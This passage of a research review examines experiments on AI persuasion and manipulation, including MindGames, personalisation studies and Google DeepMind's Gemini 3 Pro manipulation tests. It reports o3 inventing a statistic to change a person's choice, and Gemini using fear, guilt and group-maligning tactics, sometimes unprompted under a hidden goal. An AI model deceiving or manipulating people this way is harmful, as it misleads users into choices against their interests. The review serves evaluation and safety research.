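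The limits reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of feeling understood fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information.

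These results suggest that the AI won mainly by supplying more material in the time available. They don't prove it, because the researchers changed length and speed together. A long, instant reply also gives the person less time to think of objections, and a short one has less room to respond to what they said.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. The 54% increase after coaching was about 1.6 claims, so the coached debaters must have made only four or five per conversation, yet they tied with a slowed AI that made about 12. Their claims were therefore more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better arguments or judged the other person better. If so, the AI was weaker at a skill that perceptiveness should improve, and made up for it by making more claims.

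Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found another exception. An instruction copied from the levers study, which told models to use information, made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. These points measure the share of people who took the model's side, so they aren't comparable with those above. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. But a model may suggest such a call only once someone already seems to agree, so the suggestion could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

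### Several generations in one design

Few experiments compare successive generations directly. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early one, in which ChatGPT, then based on a GPT-3.5-class model, wrote more persuasive political messages than GPT-3 when the messages were tailored to their readers. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 models of different sizes using single messages and 25,982 participants. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which leaves little room for improvement once a model can do both.

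Chen and colleagues ran two experiments in August and November 2025, with 19,145 people in total. They tested Grok 4 in both and newer models from three other developers in the second. The experiments differed in design, so their raw effects aren't comparable. The table therefore uses Grok as a baseline and shows how many points ahead of it each model was in the same experiment.

| Developer | Older and newer model | Lead on immigration | Lead on minimum wage |
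|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6 → 7.3 | 3.2 → 6.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 0.2 → 3.8 | −1.0 → 3.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 | 2.1 → 3.2 | 1.4 → 2.9 |

All six leads grew, as one would expect if the newer models were more persuasive. But all six depend on the same Grok results, so an unusually poor result for Grok in November would produce the same pattern. The second experiment matched every participant with a chatbot that argued against their existing view, and Grok may be worse at that.

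In an earlier experiment by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, an older Claude model was about as persuasive as a video campaign advertisement. In August 2025, conversations with the newer models raised support for a policy on immigrants' college fees by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have substantially increased persuasiveness. Their results fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because the researchers didn't vary ability separately from post-training.

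In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) sees a clear trend in this research, from models that match ordinary people to models that beat the best available experts. The trend is probably real, since the side-by-side test of GPT-4o and the comparisons with Grok and with advertisements all support it. Its size is much less certain, because the human opponents, topics and formats changed along with the models. Linch concludes only tentatively that the 2026 models are more persuasive than earlier ones, and notes that published experiments lag well behind new releases. Both writers doubt that the laboratory results carry over to everyday life, a question that a later section examines.

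### Whether better reading of people explains the gains

None of these experiments shows that newer models persuade more because they read people better. The levers study gives the most direct evidence against this explanation. In that study, information about the participant added less than half a point, and strategies built on listening did worse than a plain instruction. In the expert study, human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

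Making more claims may even substitute for perceptiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it could raise the chance that a person sees the argument they are most open to. A canvasser with time for five points has to guess which will matter to the person at the door, while a model that makes 37 can include most of the plausible ones. This would fit the hypothesis that influence can work largely without perceptiveness.

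But the evidence doesn't rule out perceptiveness. Even without being given personal details, every model could read the participant's messages and respond to the worries they revealed. The small gain from personalisation therefore measures the value of extra information, and a model that had already inferred the important facts from the conversation would gain little from being told them.

Extra claims would also explain only a small part of the gain from choosing between drafted replies. This method added 2.32 points to the open models' effect but only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about a third of a point at 0.30 points per claim. The model that chose the replies had learned to predict a person's reaction from the conversation so far, which is close to the definition of social perceptiveness. It could also have learned that some kinds of reply work better on nearly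 everyone. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having the model choose replies using a different participant's conversation and measuring how much of the gain remains.

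## Experiments on whether understanding a person makes persuasion work

Newer models tend to be better at both reading and persuading people, but the two trends could have a common cause. A model that gains knowledge, fluency and reasoning ability will probably improve at both, even if it never uses its understanding of a person to persuade them.

Scores on very different tests rise together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models on 17 tests and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across ten recent tests. None of those ten measures social skill, but the close match Paech found between EQ-Bench and MMLU scores suggests tests of emotional understanding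 can follow the same pattern.

It is unclear why one factor dominates. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. One underlying ability may drive everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. In the second case, perceptiveness and persuasiveness could rise together even if the two were unrelated.

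Researchers can adjust for a shared cause by calculating a partial correlation. Suppose that, across a group of models, perceptiveness and persuasiveness have a correlation of 0.7, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability. If general ability were their only link, we would expect them to correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Only the remaining 0.06 needs another explanation. Scaling it by the variation that general ability leaves unexplained gives the partial correlation:

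(0.7 − 0.64) ÷ √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.06 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.17

This result depends heavily on how strongly each skill correlates with general ability. If both correlations were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.41, and at 0.85 it would be slightly negative. With only 20 models, sampling error alone would make anything from about −0.3 to 0.6 plausible. Adjusting for general ability can also remove too much, because perceptiveness may be part of what makes a model generally able. An experiment that changes only what the persuader knows about the other person avoids these problems.

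### A game of selective disclosure

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, ran three such experiments with a game called MindGames. They wanted to measure planning theory of mind, the skill of finding out what someone thinks in order to change it. False-belief tests can't measure this skill because the test-taker only watches and predicts.

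In each game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change each of three things, which makes nine effects in all. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things, and these values may differ from the persuader's.

One of the game's scenarios is about a school lunch menu. The figures below are invented, but they follow the game's rules. The persuader wants proposal A. The target likes student choice and animal welfare and doesn't care about the school budget.

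| Proposal | School budget | Student choice | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises | No change | Rises (target doesn't know) |
| B | Falls | Rises (target doesn't know) | Rises (target doesn't know) |
| C | No change | Rises | Falls (target doesn't know) |

The target gives a proposal one point for raising something it likes and takes one away for lowering it. Its choice depends on what it has learned:

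| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| That A raises animal welfare and C lowers it | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing effects | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by telling the target how A and C affect animal welfare and saying nothing about B. Revealing only one of these facts produces a tie between A and C, and the target then stays with C. Telling the target everything also loses the game.

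In half the games, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and one well-chosen message is enough to win. In the other half, the persuader can't see this information, so to win reliably it has to ask for it and then work out which facts to mention. A persuader who doesn't ask may well praise A for saving money when this target doesn't care about saving money.

Moore and colleagues calculated how often a persuader would win by mentioning effects at random. Of the nine effects, two are needed, two would spoil the result, and five make no difference. With six random picks, repeats allowed, the chance of avoiding both spoilers is (7/9)⁶, or 22%. If the picks avoid both spoilers, the chance that they include both needed effects is 34%. The persuader's overall chance of winning is therefore 7.5%, and it is lower with any other number of picks.

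### A target that only facts can move

In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions about its knowledge and values truthfully but never volunteered anything. Only the relevant facts could change its choice; flattery, emotional appeals and rhetoric had no effect. The AI persuader was o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. Moore and colleagues compared it with 124 people who had played the same game in an earlier study.

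When o3 was shown what the target knew and valued, it won 65% of its games, and people won 22%. When this information was hidden, o3 won only 6%, no better than chance, while people won 29%.

The transcripts help explain the difference. With the information hidden, people asked an average of 6.1 questions per game about the target's knowledge or values and disclosed 2.5 effects, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 effects. In one game about AI policy, the target disliked both faster development and greater public trust. o3 recommended its proposal on those two grounds in three messages in a row and did not ask how the target felt about them until the fourth.

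Oddly, people did no better when they could see the answers. Some won every game they played and others won none. In the earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) suspected that many participants had trouble understanding the instructions. The 29% win rate may therefore understate how well people can plan in this way.

### Human targets

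The program is an unusual target for persuasion, so Moore and colleagues replaced it with people in the second experiment. Each person received a set of values to act out and could earn a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. When the information was hidden from the persuaders, o3 persuaded 51% of the role-players, and human persuaders persuaded 34%. o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game in those games, compared with 2.2 when it could already see the answers.

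In the third experiment, the targets acted on their own values, which they had stated in a survey beforehand, so a persuader could also win by changing what the target cared about. The table gives the share of games won in all three experiments, with the number of games in brackets.

| Target | Persuader | Knowledge and values visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 65% (about 200) | 6% (about 200) |
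| Program | People | 22% (199) | 29% (202) |
| Role-players | o3 | 66% (35) | 51% (43) |
| Role-players | People | 35% (62) | 34% (44) |
| People with their own values | o3 | 94% (18) | 43% (23) |
| People with their own values | People | 54% (48) | 37% (57) |

Moore and colleagues also checked whether the same messages would have persuaded the program. In the role-playing games with hidden information, the messages would have done so in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. Most of the persuasion therefore didn't come from disclosing the right pair of facts.

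Some of this persuasion relied on invented evidence. In one lunch-menu game, a role-player favoured a proposal that offered pupils more choice. o3 replied that the extra options would create 15–20% more food waste and that studies show children choose worse when they have too many dishes. The role-player wrote that they were beginning to change their mind, and then switched. The game specifies only whether each proposal raises or lowers something, not by how much, so o3 must have made up the figure, which makes this manipulation by the definition given earlier.

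However, the role-players rarely lost out when judged by their assigned values. They did at least as well as the program would have with the same information, and in 19% of games they did better. Some games included a proposal that suited both sides, and people were more willing than the program to switch to it.

### Does persuasion need planning theory of mind?

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without understanding them. They argue that it lacks a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce choices, and relies on learned associations between situations and persuasive messages. This approach fails against a program that responds only to the right facts, but it works on people, who volunteer information and accept arguments that aren't tailored to them.

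The experiments support the claim about persuasion better than the claim about o3's abilities. The paper lists other possible reasons for o3's failure against the program: trouble planning over several steps, limited working memory, trouble keeping track of who knows what, a poor fit with such an unhelpful partner, and errors by GPT-4o, which interpreted messages for the program. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed eight of the 34 that disclosed something. But GPT-4o also interpreted messages in the games where o3 won 65% of the time, so its errors can't account for most of the fall to 6%.

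The 2025 study tested the planning explanation more directly, using the older o1-preview. This model too did well with visible information, where it won 78% of games, and poorly with hidden information. Moore and colleagues then changed the instructions for the hidden games. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences helped little. Seeing an example of a successful game beforehand raised o1-preview's win rate from about 20% to 60%, and having to choose on every turn between asking and disclosing raised it to 80%. Each version had only 20 games, but these gains are too large to be luck. Models without reasoning training also asked more questions under the new instructions, but they didn't win more often.

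So o1-preview could use the answers once it had them, and its main failure was not recognizing that it should ask. Moore and colleagues reasonably regard knowing when to ask as an essential part of theory of mind. But this weakness gives little protection, because it disappears with one worked example, which a company could include in its sales chatbot's instructions.

The evidence from human targets has a different weakness, which is that nobody measured how many would have switched without persuasion. Moore and colleagues compare the persuaders' success rates with 7.5%, the rate that random disclosures would achieve against the program. But a person choosing again at random among three proposals would pick the persuader's a third of the time. Targets in the second experiment could earn money by choosing well, so most probably didn't choose at random. Even so, the human persuaders' 34% is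 weak evidence that they persuaded anyone. The 51% for o3 is stronger evidence because it is clearly above a third.

Moore and colleagues also excluded any game in which the target's first choice, made before the conversation, didn't fit the target's values. This removed half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61% in the third. In the third experiment's two conditions, it removed 72% and 78% of o3's games, but only 45% and 52% of the human persuaders' games. A few careless targets could have caused this difference, because there were only 79 participants, each playing up to five games. The persuaders can't have caused it, because they hadn't yet sent any messages.

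Because so few games remained, several comparisons are uncertain. With role-players and hidden information, o3's 17-point lead over human persuaders was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and the true difference could plausibly range from 3 points in the humans' favour to 38 in the model's. o3's lead with visible information is more robust, because it was significant in both experiments before correction for multiple tests, whether or not the analysis included the discarded games.

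The same experiments also give some evidence that understanding the target helps. o3's success against the program rose by 59 points when it could see the target's knowledge and values. With role-players, it rose by about 15 points, with a plausible range from −7 to 36. In the third experiment it rose by 51 points, but this difference was no longer reliable when the analysis included the discarded games. The results count against the hypothesis, set out earlier, that influence always requires perceptiveness, because a model can persuade people without first finding out what they think. They leave open whether perceptiveness would make it more persuasive.

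Moore and colleagues expect understanding a person to matter more for persuasion when that person thinks carefully. They draw on a theory in which people either examine an argument closely or rely on cues such as its length and confidence. A model that sends many general arguments should do well with people who rely on cues. People who examine each argument may be persuaded only by those that address their own concerns. Nobody varied how carefully the targets thought, so this remains a prediction.

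### Newer models and a test without conversation

OpenAI has released several stronger models since o3, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of MindGames with any of them. o3 did no better than o1-preview when information was hidden, but comparing two models is a poor basis for predicting how later ones will do. Developers now train models heavily to act as agents, which often have to gather missing information before they act, and this could make newer models more likely to ask for it.

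The closest newer evidence is *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can create a belief in someone through actions alone. The model directs characters between rooms and moves objects. To make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, for example, the model can bring her in to see it, send her out, and then move it. Harder tasks require creating several such beliefs at once, or a belief about another character's belief.

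Six models and 40 people worked on 600 of these tasks, 440 of which involved at least one false belief. Slater and colleagues also gave the models ordinary questions about finished stories with the same structure. The table shows how often each model succeeded on the false-belief tasks.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Created every required belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
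| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The human participants succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but less often than GPT-5, the only model to beat them. Slater and colleagues conclude that the ability is growing with each generation of models. The two Haiku models are small as well as old, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of generation.

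Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly but succeeded in only a third of the action tasks, while GPT-5 did about equally well on both. Someone relying on a written test could therefore badly misjudge how well a model can plan to change beliefs, or misjudge which of two models is better at it.

The test does not show that GPT-5 has overcome o3's weakness. Its characters go wherever the model sends them, have no wishes of their own and hold beliefs that follow directly from what they have seen, so the model never has to ask them anything. In this, the test resembles the MindGames condition with visible information, where o3 already did better than people.

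All the models, like people, created true beliefs more easily than false ones. Slater and colleagues see this as good news, because it suggests that models are better at informing than at deceiving. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model, so more capable models may lose this safeguard.

Researchers can also test the effect of understanding by adding it to a model. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to generate possible objections to its claim, and gave it a separate component that predicted how far its opponent agreed with each one. This persuader outperformed much larger models, including GPT-4o, with a relative gain of 39.4%. This is evidence that modelling an opponent can make arguments more effective. However, the opponents were language models, which may respond to arguments differently from people. Training also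 made the persuader less repetitive, which could by itself have made it more persuasive.

### Giving the model facts about the person

Outside games, researchers have tested whether understanding a person helps by giving a model personal data about the person it is trying to persuade. If knowing about someone makes persuasion work, the same model should be more persuasive with the data than without it.

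Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent after the debate by 81%, compared with a human debater who didn't have them. Without them, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could have been due to chance. Having the facts did not detectably help human debaters.

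The experiment is compatible with a large benefit from personalisation and with none. Testing whether personal data helped requires a direct comparison between the two versions of GPT-4. Dividing the odds (1.81 ÷ 1.22) gives the version with personal data an advantage of about 49%. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04) and concluded that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. In September 2026, an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changed the p-value to 0.07 because of a calculation error. The plausible range now runs from a 3% disadvantage to a 128% advantage.

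Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found clearer benefits. They asked GPT-3 for iPhone advertisements aimed at particular personalities, such as one for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone reserved and quiet. Participants compared the two and later filled in a personality questionnaire. More extraverted people tended to prefer the extravert advertisement, and the same pattern appeared for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities didn't remove the effect.

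By contrast, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no advantage when GPT-4 tailored political messages to people's personal attributes, even when it was given more of them. Both the tailored and the general messages were persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the same argument for a policy may work best on nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 may model the beliefs of particular groups poorly. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they accept that tailoring might help with other models or methods.

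These studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. The iPhone study compared matching advertisements with ones written for the opposite personality, while the political study compared matching messages with a good general one. If a mismatch makes a message less persuasive, a matching message could beat a mismatched one without being any better than a general one.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared all three kinds of message in two experiments with a total of 1,300 people. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote short appeals for cancer charities. Some appeals were general, and others addressed a group defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw general appeals, appeals written for their own group, and appeals written for a very different group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might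 see an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

People rated GPT-4.5's mismatched appeals less persuasive than its general ones in both experiments, and its matching appeals no more persuasive than the general ones. In the second experiment, the averages on a seven-point scale were 4.93 for matching, 4.94 for general and 4.55 for mismatched appeals. This fits the explanation that a mismatch makes an appeal less persuasive. An experiment that compared only matching and mismatched appeals would show a 0.38-point benefit from matching, all of it due to the weakness of the mismatched appeals.

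The results for donations were less consistent. In the first experiment, matching appeals raised no more than general ones. In the second, matching appeals received 13.7% of the bonus and general appeals 11.1%, a reliable difference but worth only about a quarter of a cent. These figures combine AI and human writing. The human writers in the second experiment wrote for people like themselves, which may have improved their matching appeals. However, the benefit of matching didn't differ reliably between AI and human writers.

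The type of information may also matter. A persuader can infer little from age and gender about why someone hasn't donated, whereas MindGames showed the persuader exactly what the target knew and wanted. But the models in the levers study gained little even from seeing participants' own reasons for their views.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether information that people don't state can make a chatbot more persuasive. In virtual reality, 24 participants debated with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the headset secretly sent data on changes in their heart rate and pupil size to the model. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved towards the chatbot in 53% of conversations with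 the signals and 26% without them.

These differences are large, but they may not come from reading the person. The model received instructions to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone only in the conversations where it received the signals. About 68% of its replies in those conversations contained a question mark, compared with 92% in the others, so it may have sounded more confident. Wei and colleagues could separate these explanations by giving the model the same instructions with another person's heartbeat. If it persuaded just as well, the participant's own signals would have added nothing.

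Here is how the experiments compare:

| Experiment | What the model knew | Compared with | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Same model without them | 49% higher odds, could be chance |
| Matz and colleagues | A personality trait | Message for the opposite trait | Clear for three of four traits |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Personal attributes | General message | None found |
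| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | General message | Small, in one of two experiments |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | No signals and no instructions to adapt | Large, cause unclear |

The comparisons with general messages suggest that personalisation has a small average benefit or none. Pooling the evidence can't settle the question yet, because Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that explicitly used personalisation. The newest model in the table is GPT-4.5, from early 2025, and a more perceptive model might make better use of the same facts.

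None of these experiments tests the whole skill of reading a person and using that to persuade them, because the researchers supplied the facts or signals. A chatbot that talks with someone every day would have to notice for itself what matters to them, and could learn things far more relevant to a decision than their age or gender.

### Children and manipulative adults

Research on people also raises the question of whether understanding someone causes better persuasion. Developmental psychologists have long used persuasion to study children's theory of mind. Moore and colleagues describe a typical task, in which a child has to choose an argument that suits the beliefs and preferences of the person or puppet they want to persuade. In 2018, Candida Peterson, Virginia Slaughter and Henry Wellman linked persuasion skill to theory of mind, both in children whose theory of mind had developed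 typically and in those with delays.

Older children tend to be better at working out what others think, at talking and at arguing. Age and language could therefore explain a link of this kind, just as general ability could explain the rising scores of AI models.

Adults may need theory of mind less when persuading other people. In MindGames, human persuaders asked the program roughly six questions per game when its knowledge and values were hidden, but asked other people fewer than two. Moore and colleagues suggest that adults can rely on habits that usually work, though they may have needed theory of mind earlier in life to learn them. A language model could learn the same habits from the many persuasive texts in its training data without first needing theory of mind.

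It is also doubtful that manipulative adults are unusually good at reading people. The studies described at the start of the report gave mixed results, and they measured how inclined people were to manipulate, not whether they succeeded.

MindGames could be used to test whether manipulative people read minds better. Researchers could give people a Machiavellianism questionnaire, then have them play with hidden information against the program, on which flattery and pressure don't work. If manipulative people read minds better, they should win more of these games than others do. If they do better only against human targets, their advantage probably lies in pressure, charm or a willingness to mislead.

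## Tests of manipulative behaviour and of its success

Most of the persuasion experiments described so far count a changed mind the same way whether the model used a sound argument or frightened someone. A study of manipulation needs to measure a model's propensity to use manipulative tactics as well as its efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, published in March 2026. The studies had 10,101 participants and covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

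### How the Google DeepMind studies worked

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a policy. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, such as £1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, one of which was more effective but had a greater risk of side effects. Participants then learned more about the subject and gave their view again.

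Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. Some people talked to a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version that had the hidden goal but no prescribed tactics, and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The rest read cards with short arguments for one side. Because the cards were biased too, the comparison shows how much more a chatbot influences people than a one-sided leaflet does, but not its effect compared with no influence at all.

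The study used two measures of belief. People who initially opposed the chatbot's or cards' position counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who were initially neutral or in agreement counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the top of the scale. A supporter at 60 therefore had to reach 80, while an opponent at 49 only had to reach 51.

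Afterwards, participants could act on their final view, first without spending money and then with a small bonus they had earned:

| Subject | Without money | With money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of the bonus to a non-profit |
| Finance | Ask to see a financial adviser about the chosen investments | Stake an extra bonus on them |
| Health | Ask to see a health adviser about the chosen supplement | Give up part of the bonus for a trial supply |

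Participants learned only at the end that the non-profits, funds and supplements were all invented. Asking to see an adviser is an ambiguous measure, since a person might ask out of enthusiasm or doubt.

### Results by subject

The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Subject | Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
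|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy | Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy | Signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy | Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance | Belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance | Asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance | Staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
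| Health | Belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health | Asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health | Paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Gemini had its biggest advantage over the cards in finance. When it was told to manipulate, the share of people who strengthened their belief rose from 17% to 49%. That is just under three times as many people, although the odds rose by a factor of 4.76.

Finance stands out partly because its cards worked so badly. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, describes the AI as least effective on health. Its advantage over the cards was smallest there, but when told to manipulate, Gemini changed a larger share of beliefs in health than in policy on both measures. The health cards also did well, perhaps because they looked like focus-group reviews, and people probably hold opinions about an unfamiliar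 supplement more loosely than about national policy.

People also liked the health chatbot least, and rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The version with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants rated the version told to manipulate as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8) and more helpful, so it may have done better in health partly because it was a better conversation partner.

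People's decisions about money were harder to influence than their opinions. In finance, both versions of Gemini reliably increased the share of people who staked their bonus. The small differences in donations and supplement purchases could be due to chance.

None of these outcomes separates manipulation from good argument. In finance, for example, Akbulut and colleagues think conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details of the funds.

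### Results by country

All 12 outcomes in the table differed between at least two of the countries. Participants in India differed reliably from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed in only five of 12. On policy and health, people in India were more willing to sign, donate, buy or ask for advice, but their beliefs strengthened less often. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

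However, these comparisons combined people who had talked to Gemini with people who had read cards. They show that participants in the three countries behaved differently, but not that Gemini's advantage over the cards differed between countries. The Indian studies also used different policies and funds. The results are a good reason not to assume that British or American findings apply in India, but they don't show where people are easiest to manipulate.

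### More tactics without more success

An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning another group, casting doubt on sources such as the news media, and casting doubt on the person's perception. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a hidden goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning another group were the most common.

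The team also had Gemini talk to other AI models playing users. Gemini used a manipulative tactic in 1.9% of replies when its task was only to help the user decide, 22.3% when it had a hidden goal, and 64.5% when told to manipulate. A sales chatbot given a target could therefore manipulate some customers even if the company never told it to. The rates were more than twice as high with simulated users as with real people, so tests with simulated users may exaggerate how often a model manipulates real ones.

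All these rates depend on the AI judge, which was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human labels on only 57% of difficult ones. People also found the difficult examples hard. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement between experts and the AI judge was 0.15, and agreement between experts and ordinary people was slightly below zero. The difference between 8.8% and 30.3% is too large for these disagreements to explain, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

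The instructions to manipulate raised the rate of tactics in the policy conversations more than threefold but made no reliable difference to any of the four policy outcomes. The rate of flipped beliefs was about four percentage points higher with the instructions, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from two points lower to ten points higher. This result rules out a large benefit from the extra tactics but not a modest one.

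In finance and health, the version told to manipulate reliably did better on three of eight outcomes: strengthening beliefs in finance, and both belief measures in health. It did not reliably do better on any measure of behaviour. The team counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether tactics produced these gains.

In policy conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in the direction it argued for. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned another group or cast doubt on sources of information. If the tactics caused these differences, their effects could offset each other, so using all of them more often could leave the average result almost unchanged.

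However, the correlations are weak evidence of cause. Akbulut and colleagues checked many combinations of tactics and outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely. Gemini may also have turned to fear and guilt when people resisted, and criticised opponents more freely with people who already agreed. An experiment that randomly assigned a single tactic to each conversation could test whether the tactics affect the outcomes.

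Another possibility is that ordinary arguments accounted for most of the persuasion in both versions. Even when told to manipulate, Gemini used none of the eight tactics in about 70% of its replies. This explanation would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that models persuade mainly by supplying information.

The averages may also hide an effect of social perceptiveness. If an appeal to guilt moves some people and puts others off, a model that could distinguish the two groups would manipulate more successfully than one that used guilt on everyone. Akbulut and colleagues did not test this, and left manipulation tailored to vulnerable people for future research.

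### Manipulative assistants compared with a neutral one

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour and colleagues, 2025) included a chatbot that simply tried to help, which the Google DeepMind experiments with people did not. The study randomly assigned 233 people to this neutral assistant, one with a hidden goal, or one with both a hidden goal and a set of psychological tactics. Participants made financial and emotional decisions in which some options were harmful to them. The table shows how often they shifted towards a harmful option.

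| Assistant | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden goal added about 27 points for financial decisions and 30 for emotional ones, compared with the neutral assistant. This is closer to a measure of harm than the Google DeepMind outcomes, because those included a choice between two supplements with different drawbacks, and neither was clearly the wrong choice.

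Supplying tactics had no detectable added effect, much as in the policy studies of Gemini. Manipulation may still have mattered, because a model with a hidden goal may choose manipulative tactics by itself, as Gemini did. The experiment also had fewer than 80 people per assistant on average, which may have been too few to detect a modest benefit from the supplied tactics.

### Google DeepMind's critical level for manipulation

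Google DeepMind uses studies of this kind when deciding whether to release a model. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with people. It must also be reasonable to expect these changes to result in more harm, on a severe scale, than would occur without generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

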